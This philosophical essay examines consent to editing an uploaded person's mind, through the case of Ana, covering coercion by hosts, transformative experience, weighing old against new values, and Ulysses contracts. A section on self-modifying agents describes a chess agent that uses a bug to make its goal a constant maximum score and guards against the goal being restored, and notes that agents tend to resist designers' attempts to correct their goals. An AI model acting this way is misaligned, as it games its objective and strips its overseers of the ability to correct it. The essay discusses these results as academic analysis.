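# Consent to Editing an Uploaded Mind, Before and After the Edit

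## Editing an uploaded person and what consent is meant to do

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a human mind on a computer. Technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model so that it passes through the same internal steps as the original brain. If this worked and the result were conscious, it would be an uploaded person, someone living as software. Her memories, motives, values and loyalties would be stored as data, and anyone with access to the storage could in principle edit them, meaning rewrite them directly. An edit seems to wrong her unless she agrees to it, but it is harder to say what counts as agreeing, because an edit can change the part of her that decides whether to agree.

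### How close emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same chain of causes as the brain, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would draw on the memory itself or report having none. This matters for editing because only the emulation contains the diarist's memory in a form that someone could alter.

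Building an emulation takes recordings of brain activity, a map of the brain's structure down to the synapses (the junctions between neurons), and a computer model that combines the two and connects to a real or virtual body. Mapping destroys the tissue, because technicians preserve the brain with chemicals after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope.

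Brain emulation is well along for small animals but has barely begun for humans. Researchers have complete wiring maps of a millimetre-long worm and of the adult fruit fly, and worm models in simulated bodies reproduce some of the animal's behaviour. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to map its wiring is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and the team released it with only 104 of some 16,000 cells fully checked. Checking took experts more than three and a half hours per neuron. At that pace, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take around 300 billion hours, though newer software has cut key error rates at least tenfold. One group has run a model with 86 billion neurons, 65 to 119 times slower than real time, but it estimated the wiring from ordinary brain scans, which cannot show individual synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording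 every neuron in a living human brain will never be feasible. To emulate a human brain, researchers would then have to infer what each cell does from its structure and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) puts full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish three to eight years away, and a human one "likely a few decades away". About half a dozen companies already offer to preserve brains or whole bodies for possible revival. Costandi (2026), in *Afterlife*, reports a survey of more than 300 American physicians whose median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation, under the right conditions, keeps enough information for a later revival. Anyone who is preserved and later wakes as software will have signed the paperwork decades earlier, and may well wake on a machine that somebody else owns.

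The doubts about uploading are philosophical as well as practical. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, grants that a belief might be whatever plays a belief's part in a person's thinking, in which case software could have beliefs. It is harder to say whether software could experience something as green. If experience depends on the chemistry of neurons, a wiring diagram wouldn't capture it, and a copy that talked just like the original might feel nothing. Whether the copy would be the same person is a separate question. By contrast, Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious and could count as survival for the person emulated. The ethics of editing uploads depends on something like their view being right, because otherwise there is nobody to ask for consent.

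### What an edit could change

An edit might delete the memory of one afternoon, weaken a fear, or make a person care less about money and more about her employer. Education, drugs and persuasion already do some of this, slowly and unreliably. An edit would change the stored state of her mind directly, and she might not notice.

A host that can change the data would not necessarily know what to change. Emulation appeals to its supporters partly because it would not require a full understanding of the brain, only of its parts and how they interact. So a host could run someone for years without knowing which synapse settings make up her fondness for her sister. Precise edits would require a further science of how brains encode motives and values, which the philosophical cases assume exists.

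Three facts about uploads change the usual ethics of altering a mind. The first is that an upload can be copied exactly. Two copies of one woman share the same history until they diverge, and it is unclear whether one can consent to an edit on the other.

The second is restoration from a saved copy, a stored state that someone can run again later. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the researcher Anders Sandberg describes an emulation that dies and comes back from a backup "minus the memories since last backup", and remarks that such possibilities confuse many ethical systems. A saved copy can make a bad edit reversible, but a host could also use it to get around a refusal. The host could restore the person to the minute before the question and rephrase it, repeating this until she agreed, and she would remember only the last attempt.

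Unlike a biological person, an uploaded person also depends on whoever runs her hardware. Her brain is a file on a machine, and the machine's operator can pause, copy or change it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that all of this could happen invisibly, inside a single computer.

### Consent as a waiver

Suppose Ana is an uploaded archivist. She has a claim against other people that they leave her mind alone, and they have a matching duty to do so. If she consents to a technician removing a particular memory, she waives her claim against that technician for that act, and the technician's duty lapses. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, calls consent that releases people from duties "permissive consent." Even a nod can turn what would be a trespass into a visit. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd gave this effect a well-known name in the title of *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996).

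Consent applies to an act under a particular description, so Ana's agreement to lose one memory does not permit anyone to adjust her temper during the same procedure. Consent also does not remove other moral reasons against an edit. A technician who knows that the edit will go badly still has a reason to refuse, whatever Ana has signed.

Consent has this effect only if it is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains validity in terms of capacity, information and voluntariness. The person must be able to understand and weigh the decision, know enough about what will happen, and not be forced to agree. Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees. Medical ethics is stricter. If a patient agrees to his own doctor's request to join her study because he fears worse care otherwise, many would call his consent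 involuntary, even if the doctor made no threat and his fear is groundless. An uploaded person whose host controls her memory, speed and continued existence is far more dependent than that patient.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a patient's refusal of bodily intervention often counts even when she lacks the capacity or information to authorise it. A surgeon may not ignore a patient's protests just because she is too confused to validly agree to surgery. If the same asymmetry between refusal and consent holds for minds, an edit needs valid consent, not just the absence of a valid refusal.

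The timing of consent also matters. Prior consent comes well before the act, present consent at the time of it, and subsequent consent afterwards. In ordinary medicine, present consent overrides prior consent. A capable adult who agreed to an operation five times and then changes her mind on the day has not consented. Prior consent matters most when the patient can no longer decide, which is why people write advance directives. A Ulysses contract goes further, because in it a person tells others to hold her to a present decision and ignore a later attempt to cancel it. Subsequent consent is the strangest of the three, because it tries to waive a duty that someone has already broken.

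Consent is also different from wanting, welcoming or being grateful for something, though they are easy to confuse when a person is pleased with the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions while hoping that doctors will impose them, because they believe their religion obliges them only to refuse. Such a patient may want the transfusion, welcome it and be grateful afterwards, but the doctor who gives it has still acted without her consent. People also consent to things they don't want in any ordinary sense, such as root canals, and they may bitterly regret an operation that didn't wrong them.

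Philosophers disagree over whether consent is a state of mind or a behaviour, such as signing or nodding. Medical practice requires some of both. The dispute matters in practice for uploads because an editor could produce either one. An editor could make a person sincerely willing, and she would then sign without further editing.

### Ana's two edits

Ana has a craving to gamble. She has fought it for years, she loses money and sleep to it, and she wants a technician to remove it (the craving edit). The company that hosts her on its servers offers her a different edit, which would make her devoted to the company (the devotion edit). Devoted Ana would be happy in her work, proud of her host and uninterested in leaving.

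Nearly everyone will feel that the craving edit is more acceptable than the devotion edit, and the conditions of validity explain some of that. The craving edit is Ana's own idea, while the devotion edit comes from the company that controls her existence, so the worry about pressure is much stronger. But the company could describe the devotion edit accurately, offer no reward, promise that nothing will happen if she declines, and keep that promise. Ana could think it over for a month and say yes because she is lonely and would like to love something. She would then be capable, informed and under no threat, and the conditions of validity would no longer explain why the devotion edit seems less acceptable.

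One might still object to what she has agreed to. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, notes that consent binds only where its content is acceptable, and that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave. Devotion resembles slavery in some ways, but nobody would own Ana afterwards, and she would be free to resign at any time, though she would never want to. The law of slavery never had to address whether a right to leave is worth much to someone whose wish to leave has been deleted.

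A deeper problem is that an edit may change the judgement a person would use to assess it. A patient who gets a new hip wakes up with the same tastes, grudges and standards as before, so if the hip hurts and she says the operation failed, her complaint is good evidence. If someone asks Ana, once the edit has made her devoted, whether the company treated her well, she will say warmly and sincerely that it did, but her answer will be evidence only that the edit worked. Bostrom and Shulman have this kind of case in mind when they say that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard where "consent is engineered", even for minds as capable as an adult human's. Manufactured consent is the general name for approval produced by the act it is meant to authorise, or by whoever performs that act.

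Edits differ in how much they change the judgement Ana would use to assess them. Deleting one dull afternoon leaves it almost untouched. The craving edit changes more, perhaps more than she expects if her urge to play cards shares machinery with her patience for long archive searches. Even so, the values that led her to condemn the craving should survive, and she can use them afterwards to decide whether the edit went well. After the devotion edit, she would judge the result by values the company put in. New parents and religious converts also judge their new lives by standards those lives gave them, and few people conclude that they were wronged. Ana's case differs because the company chose her new standards and gains from them.

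When Ana is calm, she wants the craving removed, but while she feels it, she may sincerely refuse the edit. The edit would end this conflict by removing the state in which she objects.

### Who holds the power to edit

All this assumes that somebody asks Ana first. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, gives reasons to think they might not. He writes, in a passage quoted by Chomanski (2022) in *Sims and Vulnerability*, that an emulation's software and mental states can be "erased or changed by anybody with access to the system". Emulated people may have no control over the hardware that keeps them alive, and they could suffer violations they cannot detect, such as illicit copying.

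Chomanski borrows a more exact definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another when she lacks something she needs to flourish, only he can provide it, and he is free to withhold it. Chomanski turns this into a scale, on which a person is less vulnerable if more people could provide the thing, if it matters less to her, or if rules limit the provider's freedom to refuse. Ana is near the top of the scale because she needs her host to keep her running. Adults also accept depending on friends or airline pilots, but they choose to, and the dependence rarely lasts a lifetime.

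To test whether such power is wrong in itself, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to let a frozen embryo grow into a child, on the condition that the child has an implanted device permanently controlled by a man named Balthasar. The device can alter the child's personality, moods and intelligence, or kill the child. Chomanski thinks that Balthasar may accept the offer in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. In the real world, the answer depends on how well institutions stop people like Balthasar from abusing the device, so on this view the power to edit is dangerous but not wrong in itself.

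Anyone who grounds consent in freedom from domination will resist the first verdict, because they hold that living under another's arbitrary control is bad even when the controller is kind. Balthasar has that control even if he is just. In Ana's case, the disagreement is over whether a well-behaved host is good enough or whether she needs one that cannot edit her without her permission.

Sandberg's own proposal leans towards the stronger protection. Emulated people would have strict privacy, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may also need something like child protection services for digital minds. Chomanski distrusts both ideas, arguing that enforcers would be as selfish and ignorant as the people they restrain, and cites studies that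 found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. That evidence is a rather weak guide to Ana's prospects, because an uploaded adult who can contact the outside world could hire a lawyer or explain her situation to a journalist, which small children cannot do.

Chomanski would rely on competition instead. Uploaded people who earned an income could pay for protection, so rival agencies would have a reason to look for badly treated uploads as clients. People who planned to upload could sign with an agency beforehand, if the process preserved their identity. This might work well against neglect or overwork, but it depends on customers wanting to leave a host that treats them badly, and the devotion edit removes that desire. Devoted Ana would stay with her host and recommend it to friends, even though she had the money, the legal right to leave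 and other hosts to choose from.

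## Informed and free consent to having different values

Suppose Ana agrees to the devotion edit, the company makes it, and neither she nor anyone else ever objects. She was competent when she agreed, so her consent was valid if it was also informed and free. Both conditions are harder to establish for this edit than for a hip replacement.

### Whether Ana can know what she is agreeing to

The best-known reason for doubt comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on what she calls transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that these teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also change her core preferences and goals. Having a child, Paul's main example, does both, while a first taste of Vegemite probably only teaches her what it tastes like.

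The claim about learning resembles Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows everything that books can teach about colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. Seemingly, she would still learn something on first seeing red. Paul applies the point to choices. People usually make a big decision by imagining what each outcome would be like for them, judging how good it would be, and picking the best. A childless person cannot imagine parenthood accurately enough to do this. Even if she could, she would have to judge what she imagined by some set of preferences, and having a child will change hers. Ana faces both problems with the devotion edit.

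Several philosophers think Paul underrates how much people can find out. Harman points out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Krishnamurthy thinks that babysitting or raising a cat can help. Sharadin notes that parents typically lose sleep and money, and that many childless people, such as graduate students, know how that feels. Ana has loved her sister and perhaps followed a football team, so she has some idea of what devotion is like. Paul replies to Harman that a person who already knows enough had her transformative experience earlier. This reply defends the theory against the objection, but it means that the same edit could be transformative for one customer and not for another, and the company might not be able to tell which.

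Arpaly blames our "crappy" imaginations instead. Most people could work out that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach, but they have never thought of it. People also overrate their imaginations and so disbelieve those who know better, as when a family dismisses a depressed relative's account of depression. If Arpaly is right, Ana should ask people who have had the edit.

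Moss gives a reason to be careful with what they tell her. Suppose half of those who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know that her own chance is one half. Likewise, Ana can use the company's success rate only if she can rule out belonging to some group for which the edit goes differently, and with a new procedure, perhaps nobody knows what the groups are. The devotion edit has a worse problem. Some mothers say childbirth was dreadful, but every customer who has had the edit is now devoted to the company.

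A larger and better-run study might not help either. Randomised experiments compare people who receive a treatment with people who don't. *Transformative Treatments*, by Paul and Healy, argues that if the treatment changes people radically enough, the two groups stop being comparable, and the data do not reveal the mismatch. The paper is about causal inference in social science, but the same problem could arise for Ana. Suppose the company gives the edit to 500 volunteers chosen at random, and a year later they rate their lives at 9 out of 10, while 500 unedited volunteers rate theirs at 6. The ratings would look the same whether the edit improved the first group's lives by standards that both groups share, or changed that group's standards and left their lives no better or even worse.

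The company could instead measure things that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as savings, sleep or hours spent with friends. That works fairly well for the craving edit, because Ana already wants to stop losing money and sleep. It works less well for the devotion edit, because the company can count her hours with friends, but the edit changes how much those hours matter to her compared with hours at work.

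Doctors already face a milder version of this problem. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (2023) argues that the usual principle of informed consent is inadequate for transformative treatments, which do not fit its assumptions about autonomy, rationality and information. Patients also make these decisions alongside clinicians who have more power and expertise. A scholar of medical law, writing on a BMJ blog about a similar argument over abortion, disagrees because the law already deals with organ donation, high-risk surgery and refusals of treatment at the end of life, and does not treat their deep unpredictability as a barrier to autonomy.

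The lawyer seems right that Ana can consent without knowing what the experience will be like. Consent waives a claim against a particular act, and Ana can understand this act. A technician will make her love the company, and afterwards she probably won't want to leave. She doesn't need to know how that will feel, just as a person doesn't need to know the taste of Vegemite before agreeing to try it. If consent required such knowledge, hardly anyone could agree to emigrate or have a child. But if the company tells her that she will be better off, it must also tell her that its figures, unlike a surgeon's, come from people who judge by standards she doesn't have yet.

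### Judging by present or future values

Full disclosure does not settle whether Ana should judge the edit by the values she has before it or the values she has after it. A popular test in law and policy is whether a measure makes people better off "as judged by themselves", but Sunstein and Paul (2024) argue in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony* that this test has no determinate answer for some decisions. Ana is the one judging both before and after the edit, and her two judgments may differ.

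One solution is to count only the values she has when she chooses. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that he would commit murders if he took it, and he now thinks that would be terrible. It makes no difference to him that he would be content as a murderer. Steve Omohundro's 2008 goal-preservation argument is that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals in this way, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self is still working towards it.

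*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the argument holds. In one of its models, an agent chooses at each step both an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function scores whatever has happened so far between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise its total score, with each later step multiplied by a further discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Its behaviour depends on which utility function it uses to score the future, and on whether it foresees that an edit will change how it acts.

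Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it scores each future step by the function it will have by then. Its best plan is to give itself a function that awards 1 to everything, because its expected total is then 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, whatever happens in the world. They imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its goal with a constant score of 1. The agent then has no reason to win at chess and only needs to make sure nobody changes the goal back.

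A realistic agent judges the whole future by its current utility function, but foresees that if it changes that function, its later self will act on the new one. The realistic chess player sees that a later self satisfied with any result would play badly, so it leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out acting optimally, it will only change itself in ways that are just as good by its original function, at least in the situations it actually meets. For example, it might rewrite itself to run faster.

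Their third type, the ignorant agent, also judges by its present utility function, but it predicts the future as if edits had no effect on its behaviour, so it is indifferent to them and may wreck itself by accident. Firm values do not protect an agent that doesn't understand what an edit does, which is a good reason to insist that the company explain the edit to Ana properly.

If Ana chose as a hedonistic agent does, she would accept the devotion edit as long as devoted Ana would be satisfied enough. If she chose as a realistic agent does, she would refuse unless her present values favoured the life devoted Ana would lead. The theorems don't establish which way a person ought to choose. Everitt and colleagues note the drawback that a realistic agent with a badly specified goal will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. People can have bad goals too, and someone who perfectly protected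 the values she had at fourteen could not correct them as an adult.

### Wanting to want something else

People sometimes want different values, and this can be rational. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* explains this with second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want to stop wanting it. Ana feels the same way about her craving to gamble. When she asks a technician to remove it, she is judging by values she already has, so the goal-preservation argument gives her no reason to refuse the edit.

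The model that Everitt and colleagues use excludes such desires. They assume that a utility function scores only what happens in the world, not changes the agent makes to itself, so their agent cannot care which values it has except for their effects. Ana, however, might hate the idea of becoming indifferent to her sister, even if she knew she would still phone her every Sunday.

A person can have a second-order desire without fighting an urge. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in books, films, work and conversation. He could join in when his friends joke around, and would enjoy it, but he thinks it a waste of time. Still, he would like to value seriousness a little less and frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he is sure he will if he spends more time with her. It would be odd to call his choice to do so irrational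 just because he still prefers seriousness when he makes it.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who are further from having the value they want. A student may take a music class to learn to love classical music. She can't yet give a music lover's reasons for listening to it, because she doesn't hear what the music lover hears. Callard thinks the student can still act rationally on a partial grasp of the value, which she expects to improve as she learns. This also partly answers Paul, since the student has a good reason to change without knowing exactly what she will be like afterwards.

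Ana is lonely and would like to love something, which makes her a little like the music student. But the student does the learning herself, over months or years, and may discover that she was wrong about opera and give it up. The devotion edit would give Ana the attachment without her ever learning whether the company deserved it. A series of smaller edits would give her more chances to stop, though each could also make her more likely to accept the next. Callard's account therefore supports Ana's wish for something to love much more than it supports fulfilling that wish by editing her mind.

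Second-order desires can settle only so much. It is unclear why a desire should have more authority because it is about another desire. Second-order desires also often change along with first-order ones, as Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. A man who now prefers his child-free outlook will come to prefer a parent's outlook if he adopts a child, so he still has to decide which preference to go by. Edits make this problem worse, because a technician who can make Ana devoted can presumably also make her glad to be devoted. On some theories of autonomy, it therefore matters how a desire came about.

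### Weighing old values against new ones

In his own solution, Pettigrew counts both sets of values. He treats a person as a group of her past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for all of them. The present self relies on her present beliefs about the facts, but scores each outcome by a weighted average of all the selves' values.

His example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now scores the police job 3 and the conservation job 5. She knows that police work would make her value conformity more, and that she would then score the police job 10. If she ignores her past selves, she should join the police as long as her future self gets more than 2/7 of the weight.

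Suppose now that Ana dislikes the idea of the devotion edit, and that the scores are as follows.

| | Unedited life | Edited life |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's old values | 8 | 3 |
| Ana's new values | 2 | 9 |

By her old values she should refuse, and by her new ones she should accept. Let *w* be the weight of the new values. If both sets of values score both lives, the averages are:

Unedited life: 8(1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 8 − 6*w*

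Edited life: 3(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 3 + 6*w*

The edit wins when 3 + 6*w* is more than 8 − 6*w*, or when *w* is above 5/12 (about 42%). With equal weights, it wins 6 to 5.

Pettigrew's actual rule makes the edit harder to justify because it counts only the selves who exist in the life being scored. Devoted Ana never exists in the unedited life, so her score of 2 is left out, and that life scores 8 whatever the weights. The edited life then scores higher only if *w* is above 5/6. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) gives a reason for leaving out the 2, arguing that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what is prudent for you.

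Either way, a lot depends on the weights, and Pettigrew places few limits on them. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) says that a person must normally give each of her selves some weight, unless she finds that self's values morally abhorrent. She may also give less weight to a future self in whom she doesn't recognise herself. Ana could reasonably give devoted Ana a weight of 0.1. If we score both lives by both sets of values, the unedited life then wins by 7.4 to 3.6, which looks like a fairly safe margin.

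Ana's refusal isn't safe, because the company controls the score of 9 that her new values give the edited life. It could make her more intensely devoted and so raise that score to *x*. The average for the edited life is then 2.7 + 0.1*x*, which exceeds 7.4 when *x* is above 47. Under Pettigrew's stricter rule the edited life has to beat 8, so the company needs a score above 53. Giving her new values even less weight would only raise the score the company needs. As long as Ana gives those values any weight, and there is no upper limit on how strongly an editor can make her feel, a high enough score will outweigh her refusal.

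The obvious fix is an upper limit. If each self's worst outcome scored 0 and best outcome scored 10, devoted Ana could add at most 1 point to the average at a weight of 0.1, and the edited life could score at most 3.7. Pettigrew rejects this kind of rule because a man who kept thinking up worse tortures would lower the bottom of his scale and so raise the score of a lemon ice cream, which seems absurd. Pettigrew prefers to have the person compare differences. For example, Aneri might judge that her liking for a life in the police has risen by as much as she used to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. This is plausible for Aneri, but an editor could tamper with Ana's sense of how strongly she feels, which would make her comparisons worthless.

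Pettigrew accepts the consequence of having no limit, at least for parents. In his 2022 paper, a man scores the child-free life 12 and parenthood 8, but would score parenthood 128 if he adopted. If his future self gets a quarter of the weight, parenthood scores (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38, which is more than 12. Pettigrew concludes that a government may nudge him into adopting, by presenting the choice in a way that makes adoption more likely, provided the weighted scores favour adoption both before and after.

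That conclusion is uncomfortable even for adoption, but there the 128 at least reflects how people tend to feel about their children, whereas the company could pick whatever number it needed. Pettigrew does see a similar danger. He says that the government must not nudge somebody into adopting if that person hasn't settled his weights and would settle them against adoption if he thought about it. A government that shaped its citizens' ends would be abusing its power, as it would with party propaganda in schools, and he suggests that the same may go for any actor "with very significant power over my life", a group that certainly includes Ana's host.

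This reason seems just as good when the weights are settled. If Ana gives devoted Ana a weight of 0.1 and the company responds by raising the score to 60, it has bypassed her decision. A better rule would give no weight to values that somebody else chose for her and profits from. It would allow the craving edit, since Ana chose it herself and already holds the values that favour it. The devotion edit would be ruled out whenever her old values oppose it, however happy it would make her.

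### When refusing means being switched off

Suppose next that the company tells Ana it will stop running her unless she takes the devotion edit. Her old values still give the edited life a 3, but if they give being switched off a 0, they now favour the edit. Her new values favour it too, so the edit comes out ahead whatever weight they get, even zero. It would also pass Pettigrew's before-and-after test, although he designed that test for nudges, which leave all the options open. Ana would be sensible to say yes, but a man who hands his wallet to a mugger is also sensible, and he hasn't given the mugger permission to take it. Ana can use the weighting to choose among the options she has, but whether her choice releases the company from its duty also depends on how she came to have those options.

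Her consent isn't invalid just because she would otherwise die. A patient with gangrene may agree to an amputation only because it will save his life, and his consent is valid. The surgeon didn't cause the gangrene and isn't using it to get something out of him. The company, however, would be causing the shutdown itself to get her to agree, which is clearly coercion on the usual definition.

A company could instead present the edit as an offer by telling Ana that her contract has run out and running her costs money, but that it will keep her going for free if she becomes devoted. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) explains why this is hard to classify as an offer or a threat. A threat makes someone worse off than she would be in the normal and expected course of events, but "expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave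 every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with the usual routine, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. A host that regularly switched off customers who couldn't pay could similarly describe the devotion edit as generous by comparing it with its usual practice.

So we need to know what hosts owe the people they run. If an uploaded person has a right to go on running, much as other people have a right not to be killed, then the company is threatening Ana whatever her contract says. If she has a right only to the service she paid for, the company is more like a landlord who declines to renew a lease, though an evicted tenant is alive and can look for another flat. The comparison is closer if the company will send Ana's file to another host willing to run her. If the company would delete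 her, or keep the only copy and never run it again, it can't treat her agreement as free.

Pressure can also exist without any threat, as when a patient joins his doctor's study out of a groundless fear that refusing would mean worse care. Ana has more reason to be afraid. The company may sincerely promise that nothing will happen if she declines, but it could slow her down or alter her mood without her noticing, so she can't check whether it has kept its word. She would have more reason to trust the promise if she could move to another host before answering.

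Like a threat, a discount can coerce. A host might charge devoted customers 20% less than everyone else. A customer who can comfortably afford the full price is free to refuse the edit and pay it. But a customer who can afford only the discounted price, and whom no other host will take, will be switched off unless she agrees, as Ana would be.

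## Ulysses contracts and the power to withdraw consent

Ana's craving edit raises a problem even when nobody is pressuring her. On Monday, while calm, she asks a technician to remove her craving to gamble. Suppose the technician can find the craving in her data only while she feels it, so they schedule the edit for Friday night, when it is usually strongest. Ana expects to refuse by then, so she tells the technician to go ahead on Friday whatever she says. On Friday she says no. Whether the technician may edit her depends on whether a person can give up the power to withdraw her consent.

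### What the contract is

Ana has made a Ulysses contract. *Binding the Self* (Franklin-Hall, 2023) defines this as an agreement in which a person gets someone else to agree to act at a later time so that she has to abide by her earlier intentions, and to ignore any attempt she makes at that time to cancel the authorisation. On Monday, the technician agreed to carry out the edit on Friday and to ignore any refusal Ana made that day. If the technician had agreed only to carry out the edit, Ana's refusal on Friday would cancel the authorisation, as a patient's refusal would on the day of an operation.

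The word "contract" is rather loose. *Bound* (Emens, 2025) describes people who sign "contracts" with themselves to support a change they want to make in their lives, typically without meaning to create a legal obligation. A Ulysses contract requires a second person, but it can work without a court to enforce it.

The Ulysses contract also differs from an ordinary promise by Ana. If she promises her sister that she will stop gambling, Ana has the duty and her sister can release her from it. In the Ulysses contract, the technician has the duty, and Ana, as the person promised, could normally release the technician whenever she liked. She is trying to give up that power. A promise to herself wouldn't help because, as the economist Schelling (1982) points out in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, she could release herself from it the moment she wanted to gamble.

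A plan is weaker still, and it doesn't require anyone else to act. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) turns Ulysses into an office worker who walks home past a bar called the Sirens. He decides beforehand to go home to dinner, and when his friends call out to him, he waves and keeps walking. His decision gives him a reason not to reconsider, but he can still go in, and he might be right to if he learned something new.

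Physical self-restraint removes options. By the philosopher Jon Elster's definition, which Verbeek sets out, a person binds herself when she acts now to have fewer alternatives later than she otherwise would, and acting now is easier than resisting later. Ulysses could take a route home that avoids the bar. Some dieters have had a dentist wire their jaws shut. The wire is physical restraint, but if a dieter begs the dentist to remove it and the dentist refuses on her earlier instructions, they have a Ulysses contract. An uploaded person can hardly restrain herself without leaving someone else to decide whether to release her. Ana could set a timer to start the edit on Friday night, but whoever runs her machine could stop the timer and would have to decide whether to do so if she asked.

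### Homer, Schelling and Elster

The name comes from book 12 of the *Odyssey*, whose hero Odysseus is called Ulysses in Latin. He wants to hear the Sirens, who lure sailors to their deaths by singing. On the advice of the goddess Circe, he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He tells them to "bind me more tightly still" if he begs them to free him (in the translation at Perseus, a digital library of classical texts). When he hears the song, he longs for more and frowns at the men to signal that they should free him, but two of them add more rope. They untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

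Homer doesn't quite say that Ulysses is out of his mind while he listens to the Sirens, though people usually treat him that way. The Sirens promise that a listener will go away wiser, and the Dickinson College Commentaries note that this is the kind of knowledge male bards deliver elsewhere in the poem. A sane man might well want it. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc likes to ask graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They can't judge by his arguments, because he has filled their ears with wax.

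Elster named a book on imperfect rationality after the story, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and Schelling built on it in his 1982 lecture. Schelling distinguishes two ways of planning for a later wish. If he knows he will want to watch the late film, he normally makes sure his hotel room has a television. But sometimes he asks for a room without one because he knows he will want to watch it. In the second case he behaves as if two selves took turns in command, each with strong views about what happens while the other is in charge. They can't easily bargain because they are never present together.

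Schelling imagines a reversible lobotomy, which is close to an edit. It would let a person alternate between a self with a working frontal lobe and a self with that lobe switched off. He leaves open whether such a body would literally contain two people, and says only that it can be useful to treat people as if they were several. Treating them this way raises the practical question of which self to obey.

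### Why the later refusal might not count

A refusal withdraws consent only if the person has decision-making capacity, so if Odysseus has lost his, his earlier consent still stands. But people often refuse with their capacity intact. Schelling's example is Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*, whose sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Before the iron touches him, Ahab begs them in plain language not to do it. He knows what happens to a wound that nobody cauterises, so if the sailors are right to hold him, the reason can't be that he doesn't understand.

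Davis (2008), in *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract*, points out that the same is true of some psychiatric patients, who sign self-binding directives, the clinical form of the contract, and then competently refuse the treatment. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care*, reply that competence comes in degrees, so a patient who passes the usual test at t2 may still be less competent than she was at t1. That is probably true of Ana on Friday night, but it is hard to see why it should decide the matter. Medicine sets a threshold for capacity so that people who pass it don't also have to be as competent as they were at some earlier time. If a tired woman refuses surgery in the evening, her refusal is valid even if she was thinking more clearly at breakfast.

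Perhaps the earlier decision has more authority because it is closer to who she is. In *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (2005), van Willigenburg and Delaere argue that these contracts protect a patient's authenticity, and reject the common view that they strengthen her power to govern herself. On their account, every person has deep concerns that make her who she is, but during an episode of illness these concerns stop guiding what she says and does. Enforcing the contract keeps her life in line with them, and so respects her autonomy in the sense that matters here. If Ana's love for her sister is one of her deepest concerns, and gambling makes her lie to her sister, then the technician who ignores her on Friday is acting for the real Ana.

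Schelling is suspicious of this kind of reasoning because the people who do it aren't neutral. Most of us side with the self who set the alarm clock over the self who wants to stay in bed, but he observes that he writes only when he is awake, so the self that might prefer bed "goes unrepresented". He suspects that both selves can be authentic, in which case looking for the real one is a mistake and we have to decide how to treat two sets of wishes fairly. Elster had suggested favouring the self that plans ahead, since the other is usually absorbed in the moment. This works fairly well for gamblers but would work badly after a devotion edit, because devoted Ana could plan decades ahead on the company's behalf.

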